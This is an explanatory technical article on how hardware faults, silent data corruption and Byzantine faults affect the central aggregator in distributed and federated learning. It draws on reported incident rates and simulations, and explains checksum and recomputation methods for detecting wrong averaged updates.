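# Protecting the central aggregator in distributed and federated learning from hardware faults and corrupted updates

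## What a central aggregator does and the ways it can fail

Distributed learning means training one machine-learning model on many machines at the same time. Each machine uses its share of the data to compute an update, which is a change to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, hundreds of billions of them in a large language model). An aggregator, usually a server, combines the updates into the next version of the model and sends it back. In federated learning, the data stay on the machines that collected them, such as phones or a hospital's computers, and the machines send only their updates to the aggregator. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard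 and Apple's iOS 13 among the products using it.

The machines that compute updates are called clients, or workers in data centres. They all depend on the aggregator, because each computes its next update from the model the aggregator sent. Avent and colleagues call the server a potential single point of failure. However, *Failure-tolerant Distributed Learning for Anomaly Detection in Wireless Networks* (Katzef, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier work commonly assumed a highly reliable server and looked for failures among the clients.

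### One training round

A round begins when the server picks some clients and sends them the current model. For federated learning on phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds to finish training a model. Each client trains the model on its own data, then returns either its changed parameters or a gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each parameter. The server takes a weighted mean of these results to get the new model, which it uses to start the next round.

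The standard rule for the weighted mean is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{m_k}{m}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $t$ is the round number and $K$ is the number of clients taking part. Client $k$ starts from the shared model $w_t$, trains on its $m_k$ examples and returns the parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$. The clients have $m$ examples in total, and $w_{t+1}$ is the new shared model. McMahan and colleagues write $n_k$ and $n$ for the example counts, but in work on faults $n$ usually means a number of machines. The weights $m_k/m$ add up to one, and a client with twice as many examples gets twice the weight.

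If every client takes just one training step, the server can equally well average gradients and take the step itself:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{m_k}{m}\, g_k$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient from client $k$ and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Most of what applies to a corrupted set of parameters therefore applies to a corrupted gradient too, except that the learning rate scales the damage.

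Data centres commonly replace the separate server with all-reduce, in which each worker sums one slice of every worker's gradients and sends the result to all the others. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes all-reduce as widely used for synchronising gradients. Because every worker ends up with the same total, *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (Weintraub, Banner and Orda, 2025) treats it as equivalent to a server that sums the gradients and broadcasts the result. Each worker does part of the aggregator's job, so if one sums its slice incorrectly, every worker receives the error.

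Central aggregators are also still used to train large language models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system, tested on models of up to nine billion parameters, in which separate groups of chips train their own copies of the model. A central "syncer" merges the copies piece by piece and gives a group that has dropped out a weight of zero. It runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), which the designers consider more stable than the specialised training chips. The syncer treats the difference between the old model and the returned copies as a gradient and applies momentum, a running record of earlier changes. A server that uses momentum carries it from one round to the next, so a corrupted value in it would keep distorting later rounds even after someone had repaired the model itself.

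### Where an error can enter

An update may already be wrong when it reaches the server because the client miscalculated, a network link altered the message, or somebody tampered with the device. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) mentions sensor malfunctions and hardware bugs in phones, which the server's operator does not control. In all these cases the server computes the mean correctly but from faulty inputs. An error of size $e$ in one parameter from client $k$ changes that parameter in the new model by $(m_k/m)\,e$, so a client with a small share of the data normally has a small effect. But if the client reports its own count $m_k$ and a fault inflates it, that client's weight approaches one and the other clients' weights shrink towards zero.

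A fault in the server can produce a wrong model even when every update is correct. The server's processor may add two numbers incorrectly, or a parameter may change in its memory after the addition. No later averaging reduces the error, so an error of size $e$ shifts the model by the full $e$.

Finally, the server may hold a correct model but send out a wrong one. Damage to a single client's copy spoils that client's next update, so the error reaches the server one round later as a bad input. A faulty server may also send different models to different clients, which then train from different starting points. The averaging formula does not allow for this.

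*FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022), a study of simulated navigation agents that learn together, used only two classes of fault: faults in the data that the server receives and faults in the data that the agents receive. The second class covers both the server's own errors and errors in transmission to the agents. Faults on the server's side did more harm in the experiments, because averaging smooths out one agent's error while the server's error reaches every agent. Grouping server errors with transmission errors is sensible for measuring harm, since an agent is equally badly off either way, but it is too coarse for choosing a defence, because the two kinds of error need different checks. Repeating the sum can expose an arithmetic error at the server but not a later error in transmission. A checksum, a short value computed from the message, lets the receiver test whether the message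 has changed, but the test still passes if the server computed the checksum from a model that was already wrong.

Research has covered these places unevenly. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, observed that several methods could tolerate faulty workers, but all required a trustworthy central server. Buyers of a "fault-tolerant" training system should therefore ask which machines' faults it is designed to tolerate.

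### Crashes, silent corruption and Byzantine faults

The kind of fault matters as much as where it occurs. In a crash fault, the simplest kind, a machine stops and sends nothing further. Katzef and colleagues point out that losing a client deprives the others of its data and computing power, while losing the server stops collaborative training until someone replaces it. A replacement may be hard to find because the server is often much more powerful than any client.

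A client's crash does more damage if the rest of the system waits for that client. Federated learning on phones must allow for such losses. Avent and colleagues assume that 5% or more of the devices will drop out of any round, and the server can carry on once enough devices have reported. Data-centre training is usually less tolerant of lost workers. In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) killed one worker at a time in a cluster of eight GPUs. Six of the eight arrangements they tested halted, including ring all-reduce and a server that waits for every worker. A server that applied each update as it arrived kept going, as did a scheme in which workers average only with their neighbours. At larger scale, waiting wastes a great deal of time. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), engineers from Meta and elsewhere report that fully synchronous training at about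 that size spent only 44% of its time on effective work. Taking only the affected copy of the model offline while the others continued raised the figure to 80%.

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that hardware produces without any error signal, so it is harder to notice than a crash. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering interrupted training runs, describes how both can start from the same physical event. A particle strike or a low voltage flips a bit, and the flipped bit reaches the running program. The program may then still give the correct output, crash, hang, or finish normally with a wrong answer.

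Error-correcting codes give memory some protection against this. They store extra bits alongside the data, and the common type can repair one wrong bit and detect two. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that such codes do not protect against errors made during a calculation or on an unprotected link. If the processor computes a sum incorrectly, the memory will store the result as if it were correct.

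Silent corruption can be transient or permanent, which affects whether repeating a calculation will reveal it. A transient error affects one calculation. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that it leaves no lasting trace in the hardware, so a second run will probably give the right answer and expose the error. A permanent fault is a physical defect from manufacture or wear. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits stuck at 0 or 1, which fail in the same way every time they receive the same inputs. Repeating a calculation on such a circuit can produce the same wrong answer twice, and comparing the two results would not reveal the fault. Some permanent defects are also intermittent, appearing only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads. These are hard to detect because the machine may pass its tests when an engineer takes it out of service.

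A Byzantine fault is arbitrary wrong behaviour. Importantly, a faulty machine may send conflicting information to different machines. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals around a besieged city try to agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The fault need not be malicious, and the paper's opening example is a failed component that sends conflicting information to different parts of a computer system.

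Their argument applies directly to a server with two clients. Suppose client A receives one model, and client B reports having received another. Either the server sent two different models or B's report is false. Client A sees the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which machine is faulty. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unsigned messages, reaching agreement despite $f$ faulty machines takes at least $3f+1$ machines in total. In a later note on the earlier paper by Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Lamport recalls that people had generally believed three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty one. He also states there that $2f+1$ machines are enough if they sign their messages.

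A defence built for one kind of fault may not protect against another at all. Saved copies of the model protect against crashes, but silent corruption triggers no restart, and the next saved copy will contain the corrupted value. A standby server that mirrors the main one after every step will also copy the error. Aljbab and Barrak state that the eight mechanisms they compare rely on the surviving machines working correctly, and they leave silent corruption and Byzantine behaviour out of their tests.

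Majority voting among replicated servers can fail when a client is faulty. If three servers average the same hundred updates and one has a defective adder, the other two outvote it. But if a faulty client sends a different update to each server, all three compute correct means of what they received, the means differ, and there is no majority. The servers would first have to agree on what the client sent, which is the Byzantine generals problem.

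### One flipped bit among 100 clients

The effect of a flipped bit depends heavily on its position. Computers often store a parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and 23 for the remaining digits, called the mantissa. The number 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, from which the format subtracts 127 to give 2⁻¹. If the lowest exponent bit flips, the stored exponent becomes 127 and the number becomes 2⁰, or 1.0.

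Suppose 100 clients with equal weights all return 0.5 for a certain parameter, so the correct mean is 0.5. If a bit flip changes one client's value to 1.0, the server computes a mean of 0.505, an error of 0.005 that further training may well correct. If the same flip hits the server's output, the parameter becomes 1.0. The error is then 0.5, a hundred times larger, and all 100 clients start the next round from it. By then they will normally have overwritten their old copies of the model.

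Averaging gives little protection when a more significant bit flips. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it turns the stored exponent of 126 into 254 and the parameter into 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Dividing by 100 still leaves an error of about 1.7 × 10³⁶, so a single client ruins the parameter for everybody. If the server adds before it divides, two such clients would push the sum past the largest number the format can hold. This is a reason to use robust aggregation rules such as the median, which would still return 0.5 here. A single flip in the mantissa changes 0.5 by at most 0.25, and a flip of the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006.

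Real corruption is more varied than a single flipped bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and examined some 600 million wrong values. About half were zeros. In the example, replacing 0.5 with zero does as much harm as replacing it with 1.0, in the opposite direction. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had only one flipped bit, and the exponent bits flipped least often. The example is more realistic for CPUs, where a server like DeepMind's syncer runs, because the paper cites reports that 72% to 98% of flips there were single-bit.

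They also found that only about 1% of the wrong values were infinite or "not a number", the special values that simple software alarms detect. Such an alarm would also miss 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is a valid number.

Altenbernd and colleagues studied which flips do harm by flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a small language model. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Together with the GPU simulations, this suggests that the dangerous flips are among the rarer ones. The conclusion is tentative because one team simulated permanent defects and the other simulated intermittent errors on a single GPU, at rates well above those in real training systems, and neither tested an aggregator.

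For an operator, the natural order of work is to detect errors, outvote them, filter incoming updates and restore a saved model. Silent corruption raises no alarm, so the operator has to test the server's result, most simply by running the calculation twice and comparing the results. If the two disagree, a third copy is needed to tell which is right. According to Tung and colleagues, this takes three times the original computation, compared with twice for detection alone. Servers that all agree may still have averaged a bad update, so the operator also needs to filter incoming updates to limit the damage. Some errors will get past every test or be discovered many rounds late, and the operator then needs a model saved before the error and a way to confirm that it predates the error.

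## How often hardware corrupts results, and what happens when the server is hit

Research on silent errors used to focus on soft errors, the bit flips that cosmic rays cause in healthy chips. Experimenters typically assumed about one fault per million devices. In 2021 Meta published one of the first studies of silent corruption across a large company's data centres, which found a rate about a thousand times higher. Meta's follow-up paper, *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), reports a rate of one in a thousand devices.

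In a 2025 account of its hardware faults, Meta gives the same ratio and links it to the denser circuits of AI accelerators. The faults usually come from defects in the silicon, and a device may start failing its checks only after months of use. In one case, a single wrong calculation caused an application built on Spark, a data-processing system, to lose rows of data.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is the share of devices that miscalculate, so a chip that does so every minute counts the same as one that does so twice a year. To estimate how long a training run or a server will go without an error, an operator needs the number of errors per hour of use.

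### Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026) ran AEGIS, a detector that checks calculations while training continues, on language-model training at ByteDance. Over 35 million GPU-hours, they confirmed 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 different GPUs.

Only three of these 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as the training loss, the measure of model error that engineers watch, turning into "not a number". The other 15 were silent, so ordinary alarms missed them. Watching the loss more closely might not have exposed them, because the size of a fault's immediate effect is a poor guide to its lasting harm. In the fault simulations in *TrainSDC*, the forward-pass errors that changed the final loss most had caused only modest changes when they occurred.

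The defective GPUs also failed inconsistently. Lei and colleagues trained the same small model 50 times on one of them, with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it about 920,000 times. Where the correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When the team rescaled the two input matrices, errors appeared only within certain ranges of values.

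A test that runs a fixed calculation once can easily miss a fault like this. On eight machines that had already produced silent errors, the vendor's diagnostic tests took hours and identified two of them. A typical buyer would probably see a better result, because ByteDance had screened out the obvious faults by stress-testing all eight machines before using them. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier detection rate of about 70%.

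Every incident came from a permanent defect. Errors recurred on the same GPUs at intervals of seconds to days. One GPU passed all its tests after a reboot, then failed again a month later. Lei and colleagues report that *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion, although both teams studied ByteDance's hardware. An operator who catches a server miscalculating should take it out of service, since a reboot may only hide the defect.

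Removing the bad GPUs seems to have helped, since incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second. This evidence is only suggestive, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten even if the incident rate were constant.

### What the rate means for a cluster and for a server

Dividing 35 million GPU-hours by 18 gives about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. For $N$ GPUs in continuous use, the average time between incidents is

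$$T = \frac{35{,}000{,}000}{18\,N}\ \text{hours}$$

Using 13 in place of 18 gives the average time between discoveries of a new defective GPU.

| GPUs in use | One incident about every | One new defective GPU about every |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 days | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 81 days | 112 days |
| 8 | 28 years | 38 years |

The last row represents a typical single GPU server, which could act as an aggregator. A large training cluster is likely to have silent corruption every week or so, while most single servers will be scrapped before they have an incident.

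Other companies' figures are of the same order of magnitude. Tyagi and colleagues cite Meta's report that silent corruption interrupted jobs six times in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, or once per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Tung and colleagues put this at 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions, so silent corruption was a small part of Meta's visible reliability problems. Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These counts are not strictly comparable, because all six of Meta's incidents stopped a job, while only three of ByteDance's 18 caused a visible failure, a rate of one visible failure per 11.7 million GPU-hours.

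The true rate of incidents is probably higher than the figure of 28 years implies, because that figure includes only the incidents that AEGIS confirmed. To save time, ByteDance applied some of the checks to only a sample of calculations. One GPU set off six warnings in a month, but no offline test reproduced the fault. Other methods found another faulty GPU whose error lay outside the calculations that AEGIS covered.

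The figure is also an average over good and bad servers, and few servers will be close to it. If one device in a thousand is defective, a server with eight GPUs has a 0.8% chance of containing at least one defective GPU. The other 99.2% of servers may run for decades without trouble, while a server with a defective GPU may produce errors every few days or even every few seconds. An operator with a thousand such servers should expect about 36 incidents a year, mostly on a handful of machines. Someone who runs a single aggregator has only a small chance of having a defective server, so it is more useful for them to consider how soon they would notice the defect.

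An aggregator also does different work from a training GPU. It mostly adds and multiplies long lists of numbers, whereas training is largely matrix multiplication. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs gave wrong answers only in its matrix unit. Its simpler vector circuits gave correct results on the same inputs, so it might have averaged updates correctly. Of the eight machines that Lei and colleagues examined, three had faults in matrix multiplication, three in attention (the operation that relates the words of a text to one another), one in a normalisation step and one in memory. The memory fault, which flipped one bit of a stored number without triggering the error-correcting code, would clearly threaten an aggregator.

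Many aggregators run on CPUs. Meta, Google and Alibaba have reported that about one CPU in a thousand is defective, the same share as for accelerators, but this doesn't show how many errors occur per hour. The error rate may also depend on the workload. Tyagi and colleagues note that language-model training pushes hardware to its limits, which can expose weaknesses that factory tests miss. A server that sits idle while its clients train is under less strain.

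### What a defective machine does to a model

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured the harm silent corruption does on real defective hardware. They obtained 15 nodes (machines with several accelerators each) that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy node and trained the same model on both at once. Their software fixed the order of every instruction, so healthy nodes produced identical results, bit for bit, and any difference within a pair had to come from corruption.

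Because an error in one step contaminates the next, the team ran the comparison in three ways. In the first, they copied the healthy node's values over the defective node's after each block of calculations, so that every block started from correct inputs. Three of the 15 nodes made no errors in this test. On the worst node, 2.9% of the values in one kind of calculation were wrong, while on several others the share was below one in a billion. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large or too small, which is too far off to be rounding error. The errors tended to come in bursts separated by long periods without any.

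In the second comparison, the team copied over only the model's parameters, once per training step. This isolated the damage to a single gradient. They divided the length of the error, treating the gradient as one long vector, by the length of the correct gradient:

$$\frac{\lVert g' - g \rVert_2}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

where $g'$ is the defective node's gradient and $g$ is the healthy node's. The largest ratio at any step on any node was 5.1%, and 12 of the 15 nodes never exceeded 2%.

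In the third comparison, Ma and colleagues copied nothing and let the errors accumulate. When the nodes trained a model from scratch, the loss curves looked identical, but each node's parameters moved steadily away from those of its healthy partner. One node matched its partner exactly for 450 steps and then diverged quickly. Most nodes drifted at a similar speed, regardless of how often they made errors. The researchers infer that an error only starts the drift, which training then amplifies.

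Drift alone does not make a model worse. The team also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as the one trained on the healthy node, and their answers differed from that model's no more than if only the order of the training data had changed.

However, one node's loss spiked near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, and its model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the healthy node's model. Two other nodes had similar spikes earlier in the same task, and their models recovered. The node that failed on CosmosQA produced normal models on two other sets of questions. The outcome thus depended heavily on how much training remained when the error occurred.

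Each defective node in this study trained a whole model alone, so its errors were not averaged with healthy workers' results. In that respect, the experiment resembles a faulty server more than a faulty worker. Among 100 equally weighted workers with gradients of similar size, averaging would reduce one worker's 5.1% error to about 0.05%, but it would not reduce an error made by the server.

The comparison is limited because a training node does far more arithmetic per round than a server that only averages. The nodes had also already failed a test, so their results don't show how common such damage is. The measurements may have understated how often the nodes made errors, because copying values between nodes left the accelerators less busy. At least one node made errors much less often when the team copied more.

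### Bit flips in a simulated server

The most direct evidence about servers still comes from *FRL-FI*, a 2022 simulation study by Wan and colleagues that injected faults into both the agents and the server. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. In one task, 12 agents learned to reach a goal in 10 × 10 mazes without hitting obstacles. In the other, four drones learned to fly through realistic 3D scenes without crashing. After each attempt, or episode, every agent sent the server the parameters of its policy, the small neural network that chooses its actions.

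The server returned a slightly different blend to each agent:

$$\theta_i^{+} = \alpha\,\theta_i^{-} + \frac{1-\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\theta_j^{-}$$

Here $\theta_i^{-}$ is the parameters agent $i$ sent, $\theta_i^{+}$ is the parameters it got back, $n$ is the number of agents and $\alpha$ is the weight on the agent's own parameters. As training proceeds, $\alpha$ approaches $1/n$ and the agents converge on one shared policy. If agent $i$ sends parameters with an error $e$, the parameters it gets back contain an error of $\alpha e$, and those sent to each of the other agents contain an error of $(1-\alpha)e/(n-1)$. With 12 agents and $\alpha = 1/12$, every agent receives one twelfth of the error. An error that enters after the blending is not divided this way, which is why faults on the server's side did more harm in both tasks.

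Wan and colleagues flipped random bits at increasing rates, repeating each maze experiment 1,000 times and each drone experiment 100 times. At low rates, flips early in training had no effect on the final policy, because later episodes corrected them. Higher rates of flips late in training destroyed what the agents had learned. Turning a 0 into a 1 did more damage than the reverse, because most parameters were close to zero and these flips turned them into outliers.

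When Wan and colleagues injected bit flips into the maze task at episode 900, near the end, further training eventually brought the agents back above a 96% success rate. That is encouraging for an operator who can run more rounds, but the study simulated transient faults, whereas all the ByteDance incidents came from permanent defects. A server with a permanent defect could keep adding errors during the extra training.

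In these tasks, agents that shared a faulty server still did better than a single agent that trained alone and had faults of its own, because the shared policy had been trained in more varied surroundings. When the drones contacted the server less often in the later part of training, server faults did less harm but agent faults did more, because a faulty drone had to wait longer for a correct policy. Tripling the interval between contacts cut total communication by 23.3%.

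### The two repairs and their cost

Wan and colleagues tested two defences, one of which works during training. The server saved a checkpoint, a copy of the shared parameters, every five exchanges. The system monitored each agent's rewards for a drop of more than 25% that lasted 50 episodes in the maze task or 200 in the drone task. If one agent's rewards fell this way, that agent received the saved copy. If more than half the agents' rewards did, the system treated the server as the source of the fault and restored the server's parameters. With this defence, success in the maze task stayed above 96%, and the drones flew nearly as far as they did without faults.

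If agents contact the server after every episode, the server replaces its checkpoint about ten times during the 50 episodes it takes to detect a fault, so the latest copy may contain the damage. Keeping several older copies would let the server restore an undamaged one.

The second defence protected the finished policy while the agents used it. It recorded the smallest and largest parameter in each layer, widened that range by 10%, and skipped calculations involving any parameter outside it. With faults present, the success rate in the mazes was up to 3.3 times as high as without the check, and the drones flew 1.4 times as far. The check added less than 2.7% to the running time. These often-quoted gains come from checks on the agents after training, so they do not measure how well the method protects an aggregator.

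A server could apply the same range check to its averaged model before sending it out, which would catch the enormous values caused by a flipped high exponent bit. It would miss most wrong values that look normal, such as the zeros common in the GPU simulations by Tung and colleagues.

Wan and colleagues compared their defences with triplicated hardware, which shortened flight distance by 9.3% on one drone model and by 87.8% on a smaller one because it added weight and used more power. Flight distance is irrelevant to a server in a rack, so this result is no reason to reject replicated servers.

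### How far the simulation generalises

The finding that server faults do more harm than client faults should hold in other systems that average updates, because averaging shrinks any one client's error. The size of the difference will not carry over, because the experiments had at most 12 agents. Averaging over thousands of clients would shrink one client's error much further and widen the gap. The results also include transmission errors, so they don't isolate the effect of faults in the server's own hardware.

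The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format. The maze policy used 8-bit numbers, in which a single flip can move a parameter by at most about half of the available range. Large models commonly use floating-point formats, which have a much wider range. When Wan and colleagues compared three 16-bit formats in the drone task, the one with the widest range was the most vulnerable. A single flip could therefore do far more damage to a large model than to these small policies. However, the team tested bit error rates of up to about one in a hundred, vastly higher than a data-centre server should ever experience.

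Newer experiments on the aggregation step are scarce. Much of the recent work injects faults into the workers' calculations, as Altenbernd and colleagues did on a single GPU. Katzef and colleagues studied server crashes rather than miscalculations. *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (2025) examines bit flips in a federated server's memory that an attacker deliberately causes through the clients. Hardware failure rates therefore understate the risk for a server that accepts updates from unknown clients.

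The closest successor to *FRL-FI* is *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. It examines silent hardware or network errors that corrupt the exchange of gradients between workers. The workers then apply different updates, and their copies of the model diverge until training slows or fails to converge. Its remedy, PAFT, periodically resynchronizes the copies, more often when they differ more. In tests on an image model and two language models, training with PAFT recovered from many of these errors.

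It is unclear how common such errors are in practice. Lei and colleagues found no silent communication errors at ByteDance, perhaps because network links already have several layers of checks. PAFT also relies on differences between the copies, so it would miss an error that gave every worker the same wrong sum, which only a check on the sum itself can reveal.

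## Detecting a wrong sum with checksums and recomputation

A server can check a weighted mean with far less work than it took to compute. The check works because adding a table of numbers row by row gives the same total as adding it column by column.

Suppose client $k$ has weight $p_k = m_k/m$ and an update with $d$ coordinates, $u_{k1}, \dots, u_{kd}$. Before sending the update, the client adds up its coordinates and sends the total, $s_k$, as well. The server computes the mean $\bar u_j = \sum_k p_k u_{kj}$ for each coordinate $j$. The coordinates of the mean then add up to

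$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\bar u_j=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k u_{kj}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\sum_{j=1}^{d}u_{kj}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k s_k$$

The sum of the coordinates of the server's result must equal the weighted mean of the clients' sums. If it doesn't, an error occurred after the clients computed their sums and before the server checked its result.

### Finding and repairing one wrong coordinate

In this example, three clients have equal weights, and a fault changes the correct mean (3, 4) to (3, 12). To get each entry in the last column, we multiply each coordinate by its position and add the results, so the first client's entry is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

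| | Update | Sum | Position-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | (1, 2) | 3 | 5 |
| Client 2 | (3, 4) | 7 | 11 |
| Client 3 | (5, 6) | 11 | 17 |
| Correct mean | (3, 4) | 7 | 11 |
| Corrupted result | (3, 12) | 15 | 27 |

The clients' sums have a mean of 7, but the server's result adds up to 15, a discrepancy of 8. The position-weighted sums differ by 27 − 11 = 16. An error of size $e$ in coordinate $j$ changes the plain sum by $e$ and the position-weighted sum by $je$, so dividing the position-weighted discrepancy by the plain one gives $j$. Here 16/8 = 2, so the second coordinate is wrong, and subtracting 8 from it restores the correct value of 4.

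*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) derives the same two checksums for matrix multiplication, where the technique is called algorithm-based fault tolerance. Huang and Abraham introduced it in 1984. A weighted mean is a small matrix multiplication, one row of weights times a table with one update per row, so much of the research on using the technique on GPUs applies directly.

Computing the mean takes about $Kd$ multiplications and additions, and the plain check takes about $d + K$ more. With 100 clients, the check adds roughly 1% to the server's arithmetic. The overhead is this low because the clients compute their own sums. If the server summed every incoming update itself, it would roughly double its work and miss any corruption that occurred in transit.

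The identity also extends to later linear steps. If the server keeps a momentum $v$ and computes $v' = \beta v + \bar u$, then the coordinate sum of $v'$ must equal $\beta$ times the coordinate sum of $v$ plus that of $\bar u$. A server that stores these sums with the model can check them again at the start of the next round, which would reveal most serious bit flips in memory since the sums were stored.

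### Errors that pass the check

Errors that cancel leave the plain sum unchanged. If the server returns (2, 5) instead of (3, 4), the coordinates still add to 7, but the position-weighted sum is 12 instead of 11, so the second checksum detects the error. With three or more coordinates, however, some errors pass both checks. For example, adding 1, −2 and 1 to three neighbouring coordinates changes neither sum.

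Two errors can also mislead the repair. If coordinates 1 and 3 are both too large by 1, the discrepancies are 2 and 4, and their ratio points to coordinate 2, which has no error. Changing it would leave three wrong coordinates instead of two. This is a risk on GPUs, where one faulty circuit often affects many outputs. In their simulations, Tung and colleagues found wrong values at regular intervals in memory, such as every 4, 8 or 16 addresses. Lei and colleagues traced one real fault to a matrix unit whose errors mostly came in runs of four neighbouring values. It is safer to use the ratio as a clue to the fault's location and recompute the affected part of the mean.

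These checks can't detect an update that was already wrong when the client computed its sum. Suppose the third client miscalculates its update as (5, 60) and sends the matching sum, 65. The server computes a mean of (3, 22), which adds up to 25, and the mean of the three sums is also 25. A wrong example count passes too, because both means use the same wrong weight. To find such errors, the server has to compare clients with one another. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares workers by their loss, gradient size and gradient direction.

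These checksums also offer no protection against a malicious server, which can easily choose errors that cancel.

### Why the identity fails for a median

Suppose three clients send (1, 2), (3, 6) and (5, 4), and the server takes the median of each coordinate. The correct result is (3, 4), whose coordinates add up to 7. The clients' own coordinate sums are 3, 9 and 9, with a median of 9. Because 7 and 9 differ, the check would raise an alarm although the server made no mistake.

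The derivation above relies on swapping the order of two additions. A median and an addition can't be swapped this way, because the median may come from a different client in each coordinate. Altenbernd and colleagues note that, in general, suitable identities for non-linear operations are difficult or impossible to define. The Adam optimiser breaks the identity for the same reason, since it divides each coordinate by the square root of a running average.

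Some robust aggregation rules are only partly non-linear. If a rule gives each update a weight, perhaps zero for a suspicious one, and then takes a weighted mean, the checksum still covers the mean but not the choice of weights. To check the weights, the server has to repeat the calculation and compare the results. It can check a median the same way, or by confirming that no more than half the values lie above it and no more than half lie below it. The second method takes about one comparison per value received, so it saves little over recomputing.

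### Rounding forces a tolerance

The two sides of the identity rarely match exactly, because computers round after each operation and the two sides round at different points. The rounding errors are especially large in 16-bit formats. The common bfloat16 format has only eight significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 in bfloat16 therefore gives 256, and a program that adds a thousand ones one at a time gets 256 instead of 1,000.

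The server therefore needs a tolerance, and it should measure the discrepancy relative to the size of the numbers involved. One suitable measure is

$$r=\frac{\left|\sum_j \bar u_j-\sum_k p_k s_k\right|}{\sum_k p_k a_k},\qquad a_k=\sum_j |u_{kj}|$$

where $a_k$ is the sum of client $k$'s coordinates with their signs removed. The server raises an alarm if $r$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, uses a measure of this kind for matrix multiplication. An earlier version divided by the ordinary signed total, which positive and negative numbers can bring close to zero. On healthy hardware, its largest discrepancy was 389 times the median one. For a server, the formula has a weakness of its own: a single client with an enormous value inflates the denominator and can hide other errors in that round.

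The traditional threshold comes from a worst-case bound on rounding errors, which applies only when the number of terms in a sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error of one operation, is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, this product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 32 in bfloat16, so the bound gives no usable threshold in bfloat16. Even averaging three updates in bfloat16 would exceed the limit, as does a checksum over a million coordinates in 32-bit arithmetic. Accumulating the checksum in 64-bit numbers avoids the 32-bit problem and adds little overhead.

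Khosla measured the discrepancies instead. He ran 20,000 matrix multiplications on a healthy GPU, collected about 80 million row discrepancies, and fitted a curve to the largest ones. From the curve he chose a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped single bits in the finished results:

| Position of the flipped bit | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 166 of 200 |
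| Lower half of the exponent | 138 of 200 |
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper mantissa | 10 of 200 |
| Lower mantissa | 0 of 200 |

The detector caught 76% of faults across all the exponent bits, short of the 90% target that Khosla had set before collecting data. Lowering the threshold by about 15%, to the largest discrepancy in one set of 500 clean multiplications, raised this to 80%. But the false-alarm rate of a threshold chosen this way is unknown.

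*V-ABFT* instead calculates a new threshold for each row from the mean, largest and smallest values in the data. Gao and colleagues report no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration. They detected 100% of flips in the top four exponent bits, but only between 0% and 20% in the lowest exponent bit. Over all eight exponent bits, their figures average between 76% and 81% for the three kinds of data with complete results, close to Khosla's 76% despite the different way of setting the threshold. The errors that both methods miss are mostly small ones, which do less harm.

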